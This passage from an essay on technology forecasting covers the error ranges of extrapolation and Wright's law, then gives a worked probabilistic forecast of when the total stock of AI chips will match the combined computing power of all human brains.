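Dividing the logarithmic error by the drift gives the error in time. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error in the date when transistors reach a given price is 3.7 years if the forecast uses five past changes and 1.8 years if it uses 37.

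Farmer and Lafond tested the method on past data. For each year, they estimated the drift from the five latest changes up to then, forecast every later year in the data and compared the forecasts with what happened. They made 8,212 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and for the horizon, the errors followed roughly the same distribution, as the theory predicts. The simplest version of the model did surprisingly well, but a good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. They added a term for this, which makes the expected errors larger.

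These results are encouraging for extrapolation, but they apply only to technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. They judged this from each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. A real forecaster therefore also risks choosing a technology that stops improving.

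Other rules don't seem to do much better. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues used nearly the same data to compare several, including Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. According to an excerpt in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with steady exponential improvement close behind. They also found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the horizon, so the error itself grew faster than the horizon.

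Agreement between the two rules is weak evidence that both are right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares their errors and finds that in the vast majority of cases they have the same sign and a similar size. When production grows exponentially, the two rules give nearly the same prediction, so a change that makes one prediction wrong usually makes both wrong. Way and colleagues based their forecasts of the energy transition on probabilities of this kind. But statistical forecasts can all err in the same direction, as forecasts for energy costs in 2019 mostly did.

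Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. Their fitted line is

s = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement in the logarithm

For growth of 2.5-fold a year, the line gives an s of about 0.7. With five past changes, a forecast six and a half years ahead would then typically miss the crossing date by about four years. This is only a rough guide, because the underlying study looked at costs, and a total that accumulates over many years should be steadier than a price. Still, it suggests that a forecast of "mid-2032" needs a margin of years even if everyone agrees on the brain's capacity.

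### A worked forecast of the species threshold

The forecaster should fix the definition before calculating anything. Otherwise, whoever wants the forecast to come true can later switch to a smaller brain or a broader class of computers. For this example, machines cross the threshold when

chips sold so far, in H100-equivalents × 10^15 FLOP/s ≥ 8.2 billion × X

where X is the computing power of one brain. The definition should name Epoch AI's sales data as the source, and say whether later revisions count. It should also keep to the 8-bit speeds that Epoch AI uses, because a switch to memory or to measured output would change the growth rate.

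The forecast also depends on the starting date. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 news report by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites Epoch AI for about 20 million AI chips "today" and about 200 million by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI's 20 million was for the end of 2025, and it counted H100-equivalents rather than chips. Doubling every nine months from then gives 320 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

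These are the inputs:

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| FLOP/s per brain | Most likely 10^15, with a 90% chance of 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | Most likely 20 million, with a 90% chance of 14 to 28 million |
| Doubling time | 7 months (20%), 9 months (40%) or 18 months (40%) |
| Ceiling | 2 billion (20%), 20 billion (40%) or none (40%) |

The first two ranges are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The brain range is Carlsmith's mechanistic one, although he didn't attach a 90% probability to it. The stock range follows Epoch AI's usual margin of error.

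The doubling times of seven and nine months come from Epoch AI's two fits. The eighteen-month doubling time represents a boom that soon slows, and would require spending to rise by about 22% a year. The lower ceiling assumes that computing uses a tenth of today's electricity, with chips and data centres ten times as efficient as in 2025. The higher ceiling requires a further tenfold increase from electricity and efficiency combined. The probabilities are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

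Machines need 8.7 doublings on the central estimates, with a standard deviation of about 4 from uncertainty about the brain and the stock. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the brain, since the stock alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.3.

For each of the nine combinations of doubling time and ceiling, the forecaster calculates how many doublings the stock will have achieved by a given date, and then the chance that this is enough. With a doubling time of nine months and no ceiling, for example, the stock achieves 9.3 doublings by the end of 2032. That is 0.16 standard deviations more than the central requirement, which gives a 56% chance. Averaging all nine combinations by their weights gives:

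| By the end of | Chance that machines have crossed the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 11% |
| 2030 | 24% |
| 2032 | 38% |
| 2035 | 52% |
| 2040 | 64% |
| 2050 | 71% |
| Never | 29% |

The chance that the threshold has been crossed reaches 50% in mid-2035, three years later than the date from the single calculation that used 10^15 FLOP/s and nine months. The forecast has no average date because in some cases the quantity never crosses the threshold. "Never" here depends on a ceiling holding forever, so a better reading is "not without a change in technology or the economy that the forecaster didn't foresee".

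The calculation treats the slow case as if growth had slowed at the start of 2026, which it didn't. If the slowdown came only after 2028, the chance for that year would be about 13% instead of 11%. The calculation also assumes smooth growth within each case, and adding Farmer and Lafond's yearly shocks would spread the dates further.

Changing one input at a time shows where the uncertainty comes from. Removing the ceilings leaves the chance of crossing by 2028 at 11% but raises the chance by 2035 from 52% to 67%. If the definition fixes a brain at exactly 10^15 FLOP/s and the stock at 20 million, the chance of crossing is 16% in 2031, 32% between mid-2032 and early 2033, and 32% between early 2039 and early 2040, with a 20% chance of never crossing. This version is a forecast about industry, so sales figures will eventually show whether it was right, but they can't show whether 10^15 FLOP/s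 was the right figure for a brain.

New data will improve some inputs much sooner than others. If the stock keeps doubling every nine months, it will reach 127 million at the end of 2027. If the doubling time lengthens to 18 months at the start of that year, the stock will reach only 80 million, a difference large enough to show up in Epoch AI's estimates. A ceiling of 2 billion would lower the 127 million to 119 million, a change too small to distinguish from an error in the sales data. Most of the spread in the early dates comes from the range of estimates for the brain, which chip sales data will not narrow.
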